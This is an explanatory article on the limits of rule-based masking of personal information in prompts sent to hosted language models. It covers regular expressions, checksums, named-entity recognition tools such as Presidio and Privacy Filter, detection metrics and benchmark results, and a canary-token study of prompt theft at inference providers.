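# Limits of rule-based masking of personal information in language-model prompts

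## Masking personal information before a prompt reaches a language model

Masking software runs on the sender's side and replaces personal or confidential details in a prompt with substitutes before the prompt leaves the sender's control. Most people and companies use language models that someone else runs, so the text they type and any documents they attach are sent to a provider's servers. These prompts often contain personally identifiable information (PII), which identifies a person either alone or combined with other information. For example, a clerk may paste in a customer's name and account history to have a letter drafted, or a doctor may paste in notes to have them summarised.

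Masking software first uses a detector to mark spans, which are continuous stretches of text that look sensitive. A second component replaces each span, usually with a placeholder such as PERSON_1, and records the placeholder and the original value in a lookup table that stays with the sender. When the model's answer arrives, the software uses the table to put the original values back. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, call the text that goes out the protected query and the text the user sees the reconstructed output. They call the sender's side the trusted local environment, which can include more than one device. For example, if a bank passes its customers' prompts to a model, the bank's own servers are part of that environment.

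Rule-based detectors draw on three ideas. Pattern matching, as in the toolkit Presidio, searches for text of a known shape. Named-entity recognition (NER) uses a trained model to label words with categories such as person or place. K-anonymity, which comes from the publishing of statistical tables, tests whether enough people share the same combination of details. *PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on dividing an AI agent's work between a user's device and the cloud, counts both NER and k-anonymity as rule-based because they work from a fixed set of categories and substitute values deterministically, even though the rules in NER's trained model aren't written by hand.

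Masking depends mostly on the detector. As Yuan and colleagues point out, a span the detector misses passes through unmodified, however careful the replacement step is.

### Who might read a prompt

A threat model states whom a defence is meant to stop. Yuan and colleagues assume an "honest-but-curious" cloud provider, which runs the service faithfully but may try to infer private information from whatever it receives. Ganesh and colleagues allow for malicious actors in the model service or on the connection to it. In practice, the provider's staff or systems may read prompts, an intruder may copy them, and logs may be kept for longer than the sender expected. Masking helps against all three because the masked values never leave the sender. It does not help against someone who gets into the sender's machine and finds the lookup table.

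Until recently, senders had little direct evidence of how often any of this happens. Moore (2026) reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, seeded two million prompts with canary tokens in 2026 and found three breached providers, stolen prompts and ignored privacy settings. A canary token is a secret that exists in only one place, so any use of it shows that someone has read what was there. Dragos used unique web links and working credentials, including keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service AWS. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, dates the experiment to July through November.

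The earliest of the three intrusions began in mid-July, and none of the breached providers knew until Dragos told them. The fullest press account, The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), describes the largest intrusion. During a few short windows in late October, the attacker copied every request that Dragos sent to one provider. These included some requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the copying took place where requests first arrived. Real customers' requests passed through the same systems, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

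Prompts also leaked without a break-in. Sellers on a marketplace that resells access to models offered the lowest prices, turned on request logging and read the requests. The systems of a Chinese AI lab, which Dragos does not name, fetched the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. One link appeared in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt. Dragos had given the provider only the link's first eight characters, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy of the whole prompt, as The Hacker News explains.

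Some of the stolen requests carried a Zero Data Retention flag, which means the provider is not supposed to store the prompt. Among the requests whose links the Chinese lab's systems fetched, about two-thirds of those marked either "no data collection" or Zero Data Retention carried the Zero Data Retention flag. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), such a flag binds only the company that first receives the request, while every company further along the route can see the entire prompt and response. The sender cannot check whether any of these companies keeps the promise. Masking removes the spans it catches before the prompt is sent, so their protection does not depend on that promise.

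The companies involved have confirmed a good part of this. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many providers, announced in OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn 125 endpoints from Zero Data Retention eligibility, some of them only as a precaution. It added that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, lists three providers that acknowledged incidents of their own:

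- At Together AI, outsiders downloaded stored samples of prompts and searched them for credentials. They got in with an access token that an AI coding agent had published by mistake.
- At Phala, an attacker took over a server and could read requests while the server processed them, between 21 October and 8 November.
- At Novita, a routing error sent some requests on to another company, which may have read or stored them.

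Nobody has said whether the three providers that OpenRouter removed are the three that Dragos found breached.

The evidence about personal information is indirect. A stolen key triggers an alert when someone tries it, but a name or a diagnosis does not, so the experiment could not show whether anyone used the information about people in stolen prompts. Keys and web links also have regular formats, so they are among the easiest things for a rule to catch. The worst findings concern third-party hosts and resellers. Dragos considers dealing directly with the company that provides the service the option with the least exposure, though not free of it. The experiment does establish that outsiders obtained whole prompts, whatever those prompts contained.

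### One prompt and its sensitive spans

Suppose that an airline employee gives a hosted model this invented instruction:

> Reply to Ngozi Brandt, booking QK7T2M. She is the only paediatric cardiologist in Tromsø and must move her 14 March flight because of chemotherapy. Do not mention Project Heron.

It contains seven sensitive spans of four kinds.

| Span | Kind | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
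| Ngozi Brandt | Direct identifier | The passenger's name |
| QK7T2M | Domain identifier | The passenger's record in the airline's system |
| paediatric cardiologist | Indirect identifier | Her occupation |
| Tromsø | Indirect identifier | The city where she works |
| 14 March | Indirect identifier | Her day of travel |
| chemotherapy | Indirect identifier | Her medical treatment |
| Project Heron | User-defined category | An internal project of the airline |

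A direct identifier, such as a full name, phone number or passport number, points to one person by itself. An indirect identifier, also called a quasi-identifier, is a value that many people share but can single one of them out in combination with others. Many people live in Tromsø and many are paediatric cardiologists, but very few are both. "Chemotherapy" is an indirect identifier because it narrows down the possible passengers. It is also probably the fact Brandt would least like a stranger to connect with her. None of the seven spans includes the word "only", although it explicitly limits the description to one person.

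A domain identifier is a code that identifies a person or record within one organisation or trade. For example, the airline booking reference QK7T2M means nothing to most readers, but anyone with access to the airline's reservations can use it to identify Ngozi Brandt. On many airline websites, a booking reference and a surname are enough to open the booking.

A user-defined category is a kind of information that a user or organisation wants hidden but that no standard list includes. The codename Project Heron identifies nobody, so it is not PII in the usual sense, but the airline has reasons to keep it secret. The employee's last sentence may keep the codename out of the letter to Brandt, but it also reveals it to the provider.

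A detector can only assign categories from a fixed list, called its taxonomy. Cloudflare's *PII detection*, the documentation for a product that scans prompts before they reach a company's AI application, lists thirteen categories: names, locations, dates or times, email addresses, IP addresses, phone numbers, web addresses and six kinds of financial or official number. Of the seven spans, only the name, the city and the date fit these categories.

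With all seven spans masked, the provider would receive this:

> Reply to PERSON_1, booking BOOKING_1. She is the only OCCUPATION_1 in PLACE_1 and must move her DATE_1 flight because of HEALTH_1. Do not mention PROJECT_1.

A model can still write the letter because each placeholder indicates the type of information it replaces. For example, Yuan and colleagues ask how much Alice will have left from a bank balance of $1,234 after paying the $1,000 she owes in rent. A model given only the tokens BALANCE and RENT can still identify the subtraction needed, and software on the user's device can then do it with the real figures. The type does disclose a small amount of information. From HEALTH_1, the provider can infer that the passenger has some medical reason for changing her flight. Yuan and colleagues openly accept this and define what they protect as the literal value.

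### Scoring a detector

Take a detector that catches only the name and the date. The provider then receives:

> Reply to PERSON_1, booking QK7T2M. She is the only paediatric cardiologist in Tromsø and must move her DATE_1 flight because of chemotherapy. Do not mention Project Heron.

Four measures describe the result.

- Precision is the share of detected spans that are truly sensitive. The detector marked two spans and both are sensitive, so precision is 2/2, or 100%.
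- Recall is the share of truly sensitive spans that the detector finds: 2/7, or about 29%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here it comes to 4/9, or about 44%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so perfect precision cannot hide poor recall.
- The leakage rate is the share of sensitive items that remain readable in the text that is sent: 5/7, or about 71%.

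In this example, leakage equals one minus recall. This no longer holds when an item occurs more than once. If another sentence mentioned "Brandt" and the detector missed it, there would be eight sensitive spans and recall would fall to 2/8, or 25%. Leakage would rise to 6/7, about 86%, because the passenger's surname would now be readable despite being masked once.

Leakage also doesn't measure excessive masking. If the detector had mistaken the opening word "Reply" for a surname, precision would have dropped to 2/3 and F1 to 40%, but recall and leakage would not have changed. F1 penalises both kinds of error, which suits many labelling tasks but suits this one less well. Yuan and colleagues treat a missed value as the worse error because it cannot be called back once it has reached the provider, whereas masking a word needlessly reduces usefulness somewhat, and the sender can recover from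 that. For a sender whose main concern is privacy, recall and leakage are the figures to read first.

All these scores depend on what the evaluator counts as sensitive. If only the three spans that fit Cloudflare's list count, the detector's output for the same prompt has 67% recall and 33% leakage. Published figures therefore mean little without the policy behind them. Yuan and colleagues write a privacy policy for each task, ask three language models to list every private item in the query under that policy, pool the lists and search the transmitted text for each item. This method can check for anything the policy covers, but a literal search misses paraphrased values.

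### Why senders choose rules

Masking by rule is popular largely because it is easy to adopt. Ganesh and colleagues examined eleven publicly available tools for protecting prompts. Close to half had the user run a language model locally, and the rest used either specially isolated hardware or what the researchers call sanitization, which means removing, masking or generalising parts of a prompt. None used differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise, even though it takes up a significant part of the research literature. Ganesh and colleagues attribute this difference to accessibility, saying that people adopt tools that are understandable and unobtrusive.

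Searching a prompt for patterns also takes very little computing power, and NER models can be small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so the check adds little delay and can happen entirely on the sender's side. Sending the prompt to a second outside service for inspection would expose the personal information that masking is meant to protect.

An auditor can also inspect a written rule. In Cloudflare's example, a company's employee numbers consist of EMP- and six digits, as in EMP-482910. The pattern EMP-[0-9]{6} finds them, and an auditor can read it, see what it will match, and test it in a minute. An NER model is harder to inspect because its labels depend on numerical weights that nobody can read in that way. But with fixed weights and settings, it normally gives the same labels for the same text, as a pattern does, so a company can rerun yesterday's prompts after a software update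 and see what has changed.

The lookup table makes the replacement reversible. If the model's answer begins "Dear PERSON_1", a plain text substitution turns it into "Dear Ngozi Brandt" without another model. Reversibility matters most for AI agents, which act as well as write. For example, a reservation system can't process a request to change booking BOOKING_1 until software restores the real code. Yuan and colleagues consider fixed taxonomies too narrow, so they use a small language model on the user's device to propose which spans to mask, but they leave every substitution and reversal to a deterministic table. The table is append-only, so a value masked in the first message stays masked under the same placeholder for the rest of the conversation.

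## Pattern matching: regular expressions, checksums and word lists

A regular expression describes a pattern of characters. For example, [0-9]{8,17} matches any run of 8 to 17 digits. The square brackets list the permitted characters, and the braces set how many must appear in a row. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for detecting and masking personal information, uses this expression to look for US bank account numbers. The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) reports that its teams have used Presidio with language models at companies with strict data-sharing controls, and warns that Presidio isn't foolproof.

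### How Presidio scores a match

Presidio has a separate recogniser for each kind of number or code. Suppose that a customer writes "Please check order 48291035". The source code in Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer API Reference* shows how the bank-account recogniser handles the number:

1. The regular expression matches the eight digits. The match receives the score that a programmer wrote beside the expression, here 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.
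2. If the category has a checksum, which is a test calculated from the digits themselves, Presidio runs it. A pass raises the score to 1 and a failure discards the match. This recogniser has no checksum, so the score stays at 0.05.
3. Presidio compares the neighbouring words with the recogniser's list of context words. If it finds one, it adds 0.35 and then raises the score to 0.4 if it is still lower, according to Microsoft's *Example 6*, a tutorial on context words. The bank-account list includes "check", so the score becomes 0.4.
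4. Presidio drops every match that scores below a threshold and keeps the rest.

The order number therefore scores 0.4 as a bank account number only because the customer wrote "check". If the message had been "Where is order 48291035?", the score would have stayed at 0.05.

Presidio's default threshold is 0, which keeps every match, so whoever deploys it is left to choose the cutoff. NVIDIA sets a default of 0.2 in its guardrail software for language models, and CodeRabbit, a service that reviews program code, sets 0.35. Presidio's recogniser for US driving licences gives a score of 0.3 to a letter followed by 1 to 12 digits. The "B12" in "vitamin B12" fits this pattern, so a threshold of 0.2 would keep it as a driving licence and 0.35 would drop it.

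### Checksums

Payment card numbers end in a check digit, which the Luhn algorithm tests. Starting from the right, the algorithm doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the values. The number passes if the total is a multiple of ten. Real card numbers are longer, but 47282 is enough to show the method:

| Digit | 4 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
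| Doubled | no | 14 | no | 16 | no |
| Value added | 4 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 2 |

The total is 20, so the number passes. If someone mistypes the last digit as 3, the total is 21 and the number fails.

The *Credit card number* definition in Microsoft's Purview compliance product requires 14 to 19 digits that pass the Luhn checksum. Only about one in ten arbitrary digit strings passes, so the checksum removes most tracking and invoice numbers of the right length.

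The checksum can also weaken privacy. If a customer mistypes one digit of a 16-digit card number, the checksum fails, the detector leaves the number unmasked, and the provider receives fifteen correct digits. At each of the sixteen positions, exactly one replacement digit would make the number pass, so a reader who suspects a single typing error has only sixteen numbers to try.

### Scores are weights, not probabilities

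*Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026), a study of masking in payment requests, calls Presidio's scores "heuristic weights". A score of 0.4 does not mean that the match has a 40% chance of being correct. For example, Presidio's recogniser for US bank routing numbers matches nine digits in a row if the first is one of seven permitted digits, then applies a checksum that one in ten such numbers passes. About 7% of random nine-digit numbers would therefore get the maximum score of 1, even if they were invoice numbers.

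Scores also depend on the deployer's settings. In Microsoft's tutorial, a five-digit pattern for US postal codes starts at 0.01 and rises to 0.4 in the sentence "My zip code is 90210". If the deployer raises the context bonus from 0.35 to 0.45, the same sentence scores 0.46. A sample rule in Microsoft's *Adapt Personally Identifying Information (PII) to your domain*, a guide to customising its cloud detection service, scores any nine digits in a row at 0.55 as a Social Security number. Presidio's bank-account recogniser scores the same nine digits at 0.05. Programmers set each figure by judging how distinctive the pattern is, so scores from different recognisers are not on a common scale.

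### Varying the threshold on payment requests

Stantchev measured how much the threshold matters for requests that AI agents send to pay for web resources through a protocol called x402. Each request carries a web address, a description and a reason in plain text. Stantchev generated 2,000 artificial requests containing 875 labelled items of six types, then tested the filter with regular expressions alone and with Presidio's NER model added at five thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7. Each of these six setups was run on each type separately and on all six types together, which made 42 configurations.

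The threshold made almost no difference. With all six types, F1 was 0.899 at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4, and 0.898 from 0.5 to 0.7. Stantchev attributes this to the fixed score of 0.85 for number and email address patterns, which meant that no threshold in that range could remove their matches. The test included no weak patterns, such as the one for bank accounts, whose scores start far below 0.3. For those, as with the order number and vitamin B12, the threshold can determine whether a match is kept.

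The type of information mattered much more. With regular expressions alone, the filter made no false detections and had this recall:

| Type | Labelled items | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 313 | 1.000 |
| International bank account number (IBAN) | 96 | 1.000 |
| US Social Security number | 85 | 1.000 |
| Payment card number | 28 | 1.000 |
| Phone number | 32 | 0.781 |
| Person's name | 321 | 0.000 |
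| All types | 875 | 0.625 |

The missed phone numbers were in a compact international form, +14155550182, without the separators that the pattern required. No regular expression can describe the form of every name, and the filter missed every name as a result. The NER model raised recall to 0.551 for names and 0.834 for all types.

The perfect scores came from favourable conditions. Every card number in the test was an unbroken string of 16 digits, and a detection counted as correct if it overlapped any part of the labelled item, even if the rest stayed readable. Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, gave Presidio a harder test but counted overlaps the same way. They generated 100 tidy texts and 560 messy ones with features such as missing punctuation, abbreviations and typing errors. Recall for Social Security numbers and IP addresses was 1.000 on both sets. For card numbers, it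 fell from 0.900 on the tidy texts to 0.700 on the messy ones, because odd spacing and missing separators broke up the digit strings the pattern needed.

### A pattern for booking codes

The booking code in the airline employee's prompt, QK7T2M, falls outside Presidio's default categories. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists card numbers, Bitcoin addresses and official numbers from eleven countries, but no booking references, order numbers or project codenames.

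The driving-licence recogniser comes closest to matching. One form it accepts is letter, digit, letter, digit, letter, which K7T2M would fit, but the Q in front prevents a match because the expression must begin at the start of a word. The word "booking" doesn't help because context words can only raise the score of an existing match.

A custom pattern for any six capitals or digits would catch the booking reference "QK7T2M", but it would also match "Brandt" and "flight" in the employee's prompt, because Presidio ignores case by default. "Tromsø" would not match because ø is not among the letters A to Z. If the airline masked all three matches, the provider would receive BOOKING_3 in place of "flight" in the statement that a passenger must move her 14 March flight.

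Making the pattern case-sensitive fixes this prompt, but it would still match words that customers write in capitals, such as URGENT, REFUND and CANCEL, and amounts such as 250000. The airline could also require at least one letter and one digit. But if it draws its codes at random from 26 letters and 10 digits, about 14% of them, or (26/36)⁶, contain no digit, and the stricter pattern would miss them.

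Presidio also accepts an allow list of words to leave unmasked. By default it compares words exactly, so an entry for "URGENT" does not cover "Urgent".

### Why precision collapses

Because booking codes are rare among the words in a prompt, even a pattern with a small error rate can mask mostly other words. Suppose the airline's staff send prompts containing a million words a day, and 200 of those words are booking codes. If the pattern finds all 200 but also matches 0.5% of the other words, it wrongly masks about 5,000 words a day. Only 200 of the roughly 5,200 masked words are then booking codes, a precision of just under 4%.

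In general,

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of words that are booking codes, r is recall, and f is the share of other words that the pattern also matches. In the example p is 0.0002, r is 1 and f is 0.005. If the airline ran the same pattern on a form field in which half the entries were booking codes, p would be 0.5 and precision would be 99.5%. To reach even 90% precision on the prompts, the pattern could match only about one in 45,000 of the other words.

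Test results from one kind of text may therefore not hold for another. Stantchev's regular expressions had perfect precision on a corpus in which 36% of requests contained personal information, a much higher rate than in this example. In Zafar and Nowaczyk's messy texts, Presidio's date recogniser found every date of birth, but it also marked stray numbers such as 6574 and 79327, and its precision was 0.492. In mathematics tutoring, for example, numbers like these may be what the user is asking about.

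The airline has a better option because it knows which codes it has issued. Its software could look up each candidate in the reservation system and mask only the real codes. Suppose two million codes are active, out of 36⁶ (about 2.2 billion) possible ones. If the airline assigns codes at random, a given six-letter word has less than a 0.1% chance of being an active code. About five of the 5,000 false matches would remain, and precision would rise to about 98%. But the masking software would need access to the reservation system, and it would miss mistyped codes and any that the system no longer holds.

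### Three conditions for a pattern to work

A pattern works when its author knows the format in advance, the format is fixed, and few other strings share it.

| Item | Known in advance? | Fixed? | Shared by few other strings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card number | Yes | Mostly, though spacing varies | Yes, given the length and the Luhn test |
| Order number | By the company that issues it | Usually | Only if it has a distinctive form |
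| Number spelled out in words | Only in part | No | Yes, if it is long |
| Number split across two messages | Yes, for the whole number | No | No, because each part looks like any short number |
| Project codename | Only if someone supplies it | No common format | Often not |

An order number of eight plain digits meets the first two conditions but not the third. With a prefix such as ORD-, it would meet all three.

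A number spelled out in words contains no digits for the pattern to match, although a person or a language model can read it easily. Zafar and Nowaczyk found the same problem with email addresses such as "eugenewalker at example dot com", which Presidio missed because its pattern requires the usual symbols. Software could convert number words to digits before searching, but it would need another rule for each variant, such as "double seven" or "oh" for zero. People can also disguise information deliberately. Stantchev lists encoded text, split values and look-alike characters among the disguises the payment filter doesn't handle.

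If a customer sends the first eight digits of a card number in one message and the last eight in the next, neither half is long enough to match the card pattern. Searching the whole conversation might reveal the full number if the software can ignore the words in between, but by then the first half has already reached the provider.

A codename such as Project Heron has no fixed format, so the airline has to supply the name. It can do this in Presidio with a deny list, a list of words to detect. Presidio turns the list into a regular expression and gives every match a score of 1 by default. An entry for "Heron" matches the codename in the employee's prompt, but it also matches the bird in a question about wildlife. It misses "Herons" and the misspelling "Herron". It also misses the file name Project_Heron_budget, because Presidio treats the underscore as part of a word. The list protects only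 the projects somebody has remembered to add.

### Where custom patterns do well

Many organisations know their own formats exactly, so they can write accurate custom patterns with little effort. Cloudflare recommends regular expressions for organisation-specific identifiers with a known, predictable format. Its examples include employee numbers, patient records such as PAT/2024/00391 and internal accounts such as ACCT-XX-99999. All begin with a fixed prefix that few other strings share, so they avoid the base-rate problem of the booking code.

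Regular expressions are also fast. In Stantchev's timing test, 99% of searches took no more than 0.02 milliseconds. But the software has to search the whole prompt. Cloudflare's custom rules inspect only a limited part of each request, and the limit depends on the customer's plan, so an identifier near the end of a long document could pass unchecked.

Custom patterns still need testing, because it is easy to make small mistakes in a regular expression. Microsoft's sample rule for Social Security numbers is meant to accept numbers with full stops between the groups. In a regular expression, a plain full stop stands for any character, including a digit, so the rule also matches any 11 digits in a row. It would give the phone number +14155550182 a score of 0.65 as a Social Security number, higher than the 0.55 it gives a real one written without separators. In Presidio's driving-licence expression,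 one alternative lacks its opening bracket, so the recogniser misses codes made of two letters and two digits, such as AB12. A programmer can correct either mistake by adding at most a few characters to a single line.

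## Named-entity recognition and the mentions it misses

Unlike regular expressions, named-entity recognition (NER) can find names, because it also uses the surrounding words. In "Reply to Ngozi Brandt", for example, the capitals and the words "Reply to" suggest a person even if the name is unfamiliar.

Privacy Filter is an NER model made for masking and small enough to run on a laptop. OpenAI (2026) released it in April with a model card, which describes how the model works and how it did in tests. OpenAI first trained it to predict text, like an ordinary language model. It then replaced the part that outputs text with one that outputs labels, and trained the model again on labelled examples.

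### Labelling each token

Privacy Filter divides a text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and chooses a label for each. It has eight categories: people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Each category has four tags that show where a span starts and stops:

- B (begin) marks the first token of a longer span.
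- I (inside) marks a token in the middle.
- E (end) marks the last token.
- S (single) marks a span that consists of one token.

Every other token gets O, the background label. Eight categories with four tags each, plus O, make 33 labels. For each token, the model calculates a score for every label and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

A person tagging the first sentence of the airline employee's prompt, with each word as one token, would produce this:

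| Token | Label |
|---|---|
| Reply | O |
| to | O |
| Ngozi | B-private_person |
| Brandt | E-private_person |
| , | O |
| booking | O |
| QK7T2M | S-account_number or O |
| . | O |

The real model would probably split "Ngozi" into two or more tokens, and those after the first would get the I tag. It is unclear whether the booking code counts as an account number, which OpenAI defines to include any "other account identifier". In the example in OpenAI's announcement of the model, an account-number placeholder replaces a project file number.

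### Choosing a consistent sequence

If the software simply took the most probable label for each token, the labels might not fit together. Suppose that the model gives these probabilities for the passenger's name, with all other labels at zero:

| Token | O | B | E | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngozi | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Brandt | 0.15 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Considered separately, the most probable labels are S for "Ngozi" and E for "Brandt", but this pair is not permitted because E can only end a span that began with B. The software can instead multiply the probabilities for each permitted pair and choose the pair with the highest result. B followed by E gives 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24, and the next best pair, S followed by S, gives 0.11, so the whole name becomes one span. Triton AI, a service at the University of California, San Diego, offers Privacy Filter in a form that returns only the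 scores, and warns developers that span boundaries may be inconsistent if they skip this step.

The eight tokens in the sentence have 33⁸, or about 1.4 trillion, possible sequences of labels. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. It moves from left to right and keeps, for each label, only the best sequence so far that ends in that label. It can discard the others because whatever comes next would change the scores of all sequences ending in that label by the same factor. Each step after the first token compares at most 33 × 33 = 1,089 combinations, so the seven steps need at most 7,623 comparisons.

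Privacy Filter's decoder also has adjustable scores for starting, continuing and ending a span, which let a company trade precision for recall. Suppose the model is less sure about the name and gives each word a 0.6 probability of being background, with 0.3 for B on "Ngozi" and 0.3 for E on "Brandt". Labeling both words as background scores 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6), while labeling them as a name scores 0.09 (0.3 × 0.3), so the name stays readable. A setting that multiplies the score by five whenever a span starts would raise 0.09 to 0.45, and the software would mask the name. It would also mask any two ordinary words with the same probabilities.

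### Missing labels and missed mentions

A tagger can leave a sensitive item readable because it has no label for that kind of item. None of Privacy Filter's eight categories covers the codename Project Heron, so the codename would stay in the prompt even if the model worked perfectly. A mention is missed when the model has a suitable label but fails to apply it, as when it tags the name "Ngozi Brandt" as background. Changing the decoder's settings may recover a missed name, but it cannot add a label for codenames.

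Test scores often combine two failures, not covering a type of information and missing mentions of a type that is covered. *PIIBench* (2026) merges ten public datasets into one test with 48 types of information. All eight systems tested had F1 below 0.14, but none covered more than a small fraction of the types, so the scores are weak evidence of how well each system finds the types it does cover.

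NER often misses names that were rare in its training data. *Prεεmpt* (2025), a study of a system that encrypts names in prompts, found that NER missed "Co-tan" and "Paradise Arnoldo". NER also missed the second of two neighbouring names, such as an actor's name in brackets after a character's name in a film summary.

Many names have other meanings, such as May (a month) and Jordan (a country). *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) adds that naming customs, such as name order and the use of family names, differ between cultures, and that earlier research found demographic bias in many name detectors. The same software may therefore protect some customers better than others. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter may miss uncommon names, regional naming conventions, initials and people referred to mainly by titles.

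Capital letters are an important clue to named entities in English. *Trusted Knowledge Extraction for Operations and Maintenance Intelligence* (2025) tested an older NER tool from the programming library NLTK on aviation records. The tool found no entities when the text was in lower case. When the same text was in capitals, it labelled every entity it found as an organisation.

Sentence structure also affects which names NER detects. The NER model in Stantchev's payment filter missed almost half the names because many of them were inside web addresses, where no grammar marks them as names. It reliably detected about five of the eleven forms in which names appeared in the test, all of them full names in ordinary description text.

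It is harder to judge from the available tests how well detectors find initials. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 generated texts in 25 languages. Presidio found 23% of items written in full and 2% of shortened ones, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a Social Security number. Even the 23% is low, partly because Presidio's default categories do not cover all 51 types of information in the test. Two large language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 78% and 84% of the shortened items.

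Privacy Filter did well in OpenAI's own test of very short names, with a recall of 0.958. But the test had only 24 examples, and their wording made the names easy to spot. One example included the statement that a patient's legal name was recorded exactly as "J. Lin".

### Names and places in messy English

Zafar and Nowaczyk's comparison of tidy and messy texts, which exposed the weaknesses of Presidio's card and email patterns, also covered names and places. The messy texts came from eight templates for each of seven kinds of mess, including run-on sentences and mixed English and Spanish, and contained 2,330 labelled items. Zafar and Nowaczyk tested Presidio, the widely used NER library spaCy, and Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model instructed to list the personal information.

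| Measure | Text | spaCy | Presidio | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, names | Tidy | 0.967 | 0.967 | 0.733 |
| Recall, names | Messy | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.777 |
| Recall, locations | Tidy | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.938 |
| Recall, locations | Messy | 0.457 | 0.457 | 0.471 |
| F1, all supported types | Tidy | 0.755 | 0.818 | 0.921 |
| F1, all supported types | Messy | 0.691 | 0.762 | 0.848 |

Presidio and spaCy have the same recall for names and locations because Presidio by default uses spaCy to find them. Their overall F1 scores are not directly comparable because Zafar and Nowaczyk scored each system only on the entity types it fully supports, which for spaCy were just names and locations.

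The messy texts barely affected spaCy's recall for names, but this may not hold for a name like Ngozi Brandt. The test names came from Faker, a program that generates artificial data. Those quoted in the study, such as Kimberly Snyder and Raymond Shannon, are mostly familiar in English and keep their capitals even in careless messages. Faker also invented the city names, including Salaston and Kellieborough, which no model could have learned as places, so real cities might be easier to find.

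Recall in this test also differs from the share of items that masking would hide. A detection counted only if it had the right type. Qwen often included the city in a longer address span, which counted as a missed location although masking the span would have hidden the city. It also labelled many card numbers as Social Security numbers, which would have given them the wrong placeholder but still kept them from the provider. Counting any overlap as a detection can instead make recall too high, because an item counts as detected even if masking would leave part of it visible.

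On texts with typing errors, F1 was 0.522 for spaCy, 0.659 for Presidio and 0.869 for Qwen, whose training data probably included many misspellings. But Qwen returned an empty list for a casual message that contained the name Daniel Singh and an email address. The software could not parse Qwen's output for 14 of the 560 messy texts. A company that uses such a model has to decide whether to block the prompt or send it unmasked when this happens.

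Singh (2025), in *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models*, reported much worse results from a broader test. Singh used language models to write 17,000 sentences containing 16 types of personal information, then ran Presidio and two trained detectors, Piiranha and StarPII, on every sentence. Some sentences tested basic recognition, while others had ambiguous contexts, noisy text, new kinds of entity, several languages or deliberate disguises.

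The detector found nothing in 28% of the resulting 51,000 outputs and assigned the wrong type in 67%. The 28% is more worrying for masking, because every sentence contained something to hide. The 67% does not measure how much information would have leaked, because many of the wrongly labelled items would still have been masked, and some of the wrong labels may reflect differences between the detectors' categories and Singh's 16 types.

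### When the clue is missing or far away

OpenAI measured how much Privacy Filter depends on nearby words. It generated about 1,200 short English examples in each of three forms: the sensitive value alone, the value after a phrase such as "This is my home landline number", and the value before such a phrase. Recall varied widely:

| Category | Value alone | Clue before | Clue after |
|---|---|---|---|
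| Person | 0.885 | 0.994 | 0.955 |
| Phone number | 0.318 | 0.919 | 0.574 |
| Address | 0.214 | 0.414 | 0.368 |
| All eight categories | 0.584 | 0.863 | 0.705 |

If a chatbot asks for a phone number, the user may reply with only the digits. Software that checks each message separately would then process the number without the clue in the chatbot's question. In this test, the filter missed about two-thirds of phone numbers that appeared without a clue.

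A model can also miss personal information when the clue that identifies it is too far away. In another test, the text introduces "marigold" early on as a code word for an electricity account number, then gives the number much later with only that word beside it. Privacy Filter found fewer of these numbers as the distance grew, which OpenAI attributes to a lack of similar examples in the training data.

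Privacy Filter accepts up to 128,000 tokens at once, but each of its eight layers combines information only from tokens up to 128 places away, so information can travel at most 8 × 128 = 1,024 tokens. If "marigold" is defined more than 1,024 tokens before the account number, the definition cannot affect the account number's scores, however much the model is trained.

Privacy Filter had mixed results on disguised values. Its recall was 0.976 for email and web addresses written with words or brackets in place of the usual symbols, a form that Presidio's email pattern misses. Recall was 0.674 when digits were written as words and 0.631 when unusual spaces broke up the value. Precision was only 0.273 for text in the phonetic alphabet, where code words such as Charlie and Oscar look like names. When OpenAI split a LinkedIn address over several lines, the filter marked two fragments as people and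 left the rest readable.

### Other languages

An English NER model may not work on messages in other languages. Presidio needs a suitable spaCy model for each language. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) tested Presidio on customer-support messages in English, French, German and Spanish, using the matching model for each. Presidio's F1 was 0.430 in English and between 0.366 and 0.414 in the other three languages. Privacy Filter scored between 0.596 and 0.645 in the same four languages. In languages without a spaCy model, Presidio falls back on English or has no coverage.

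OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on multilingual examples it generated itself. When the clue came before the value, recall was 0.956 in English and between 0.715 and 0.821 in eleven other languages. OpenAI elsewhere reports recall of 0.863 for what appear to be the same English examples, so these figures are best compared only with each other. In a separate test of 13 languages, F1 ranged from 0.758 in Hausa to 0.933 in Portuguese.

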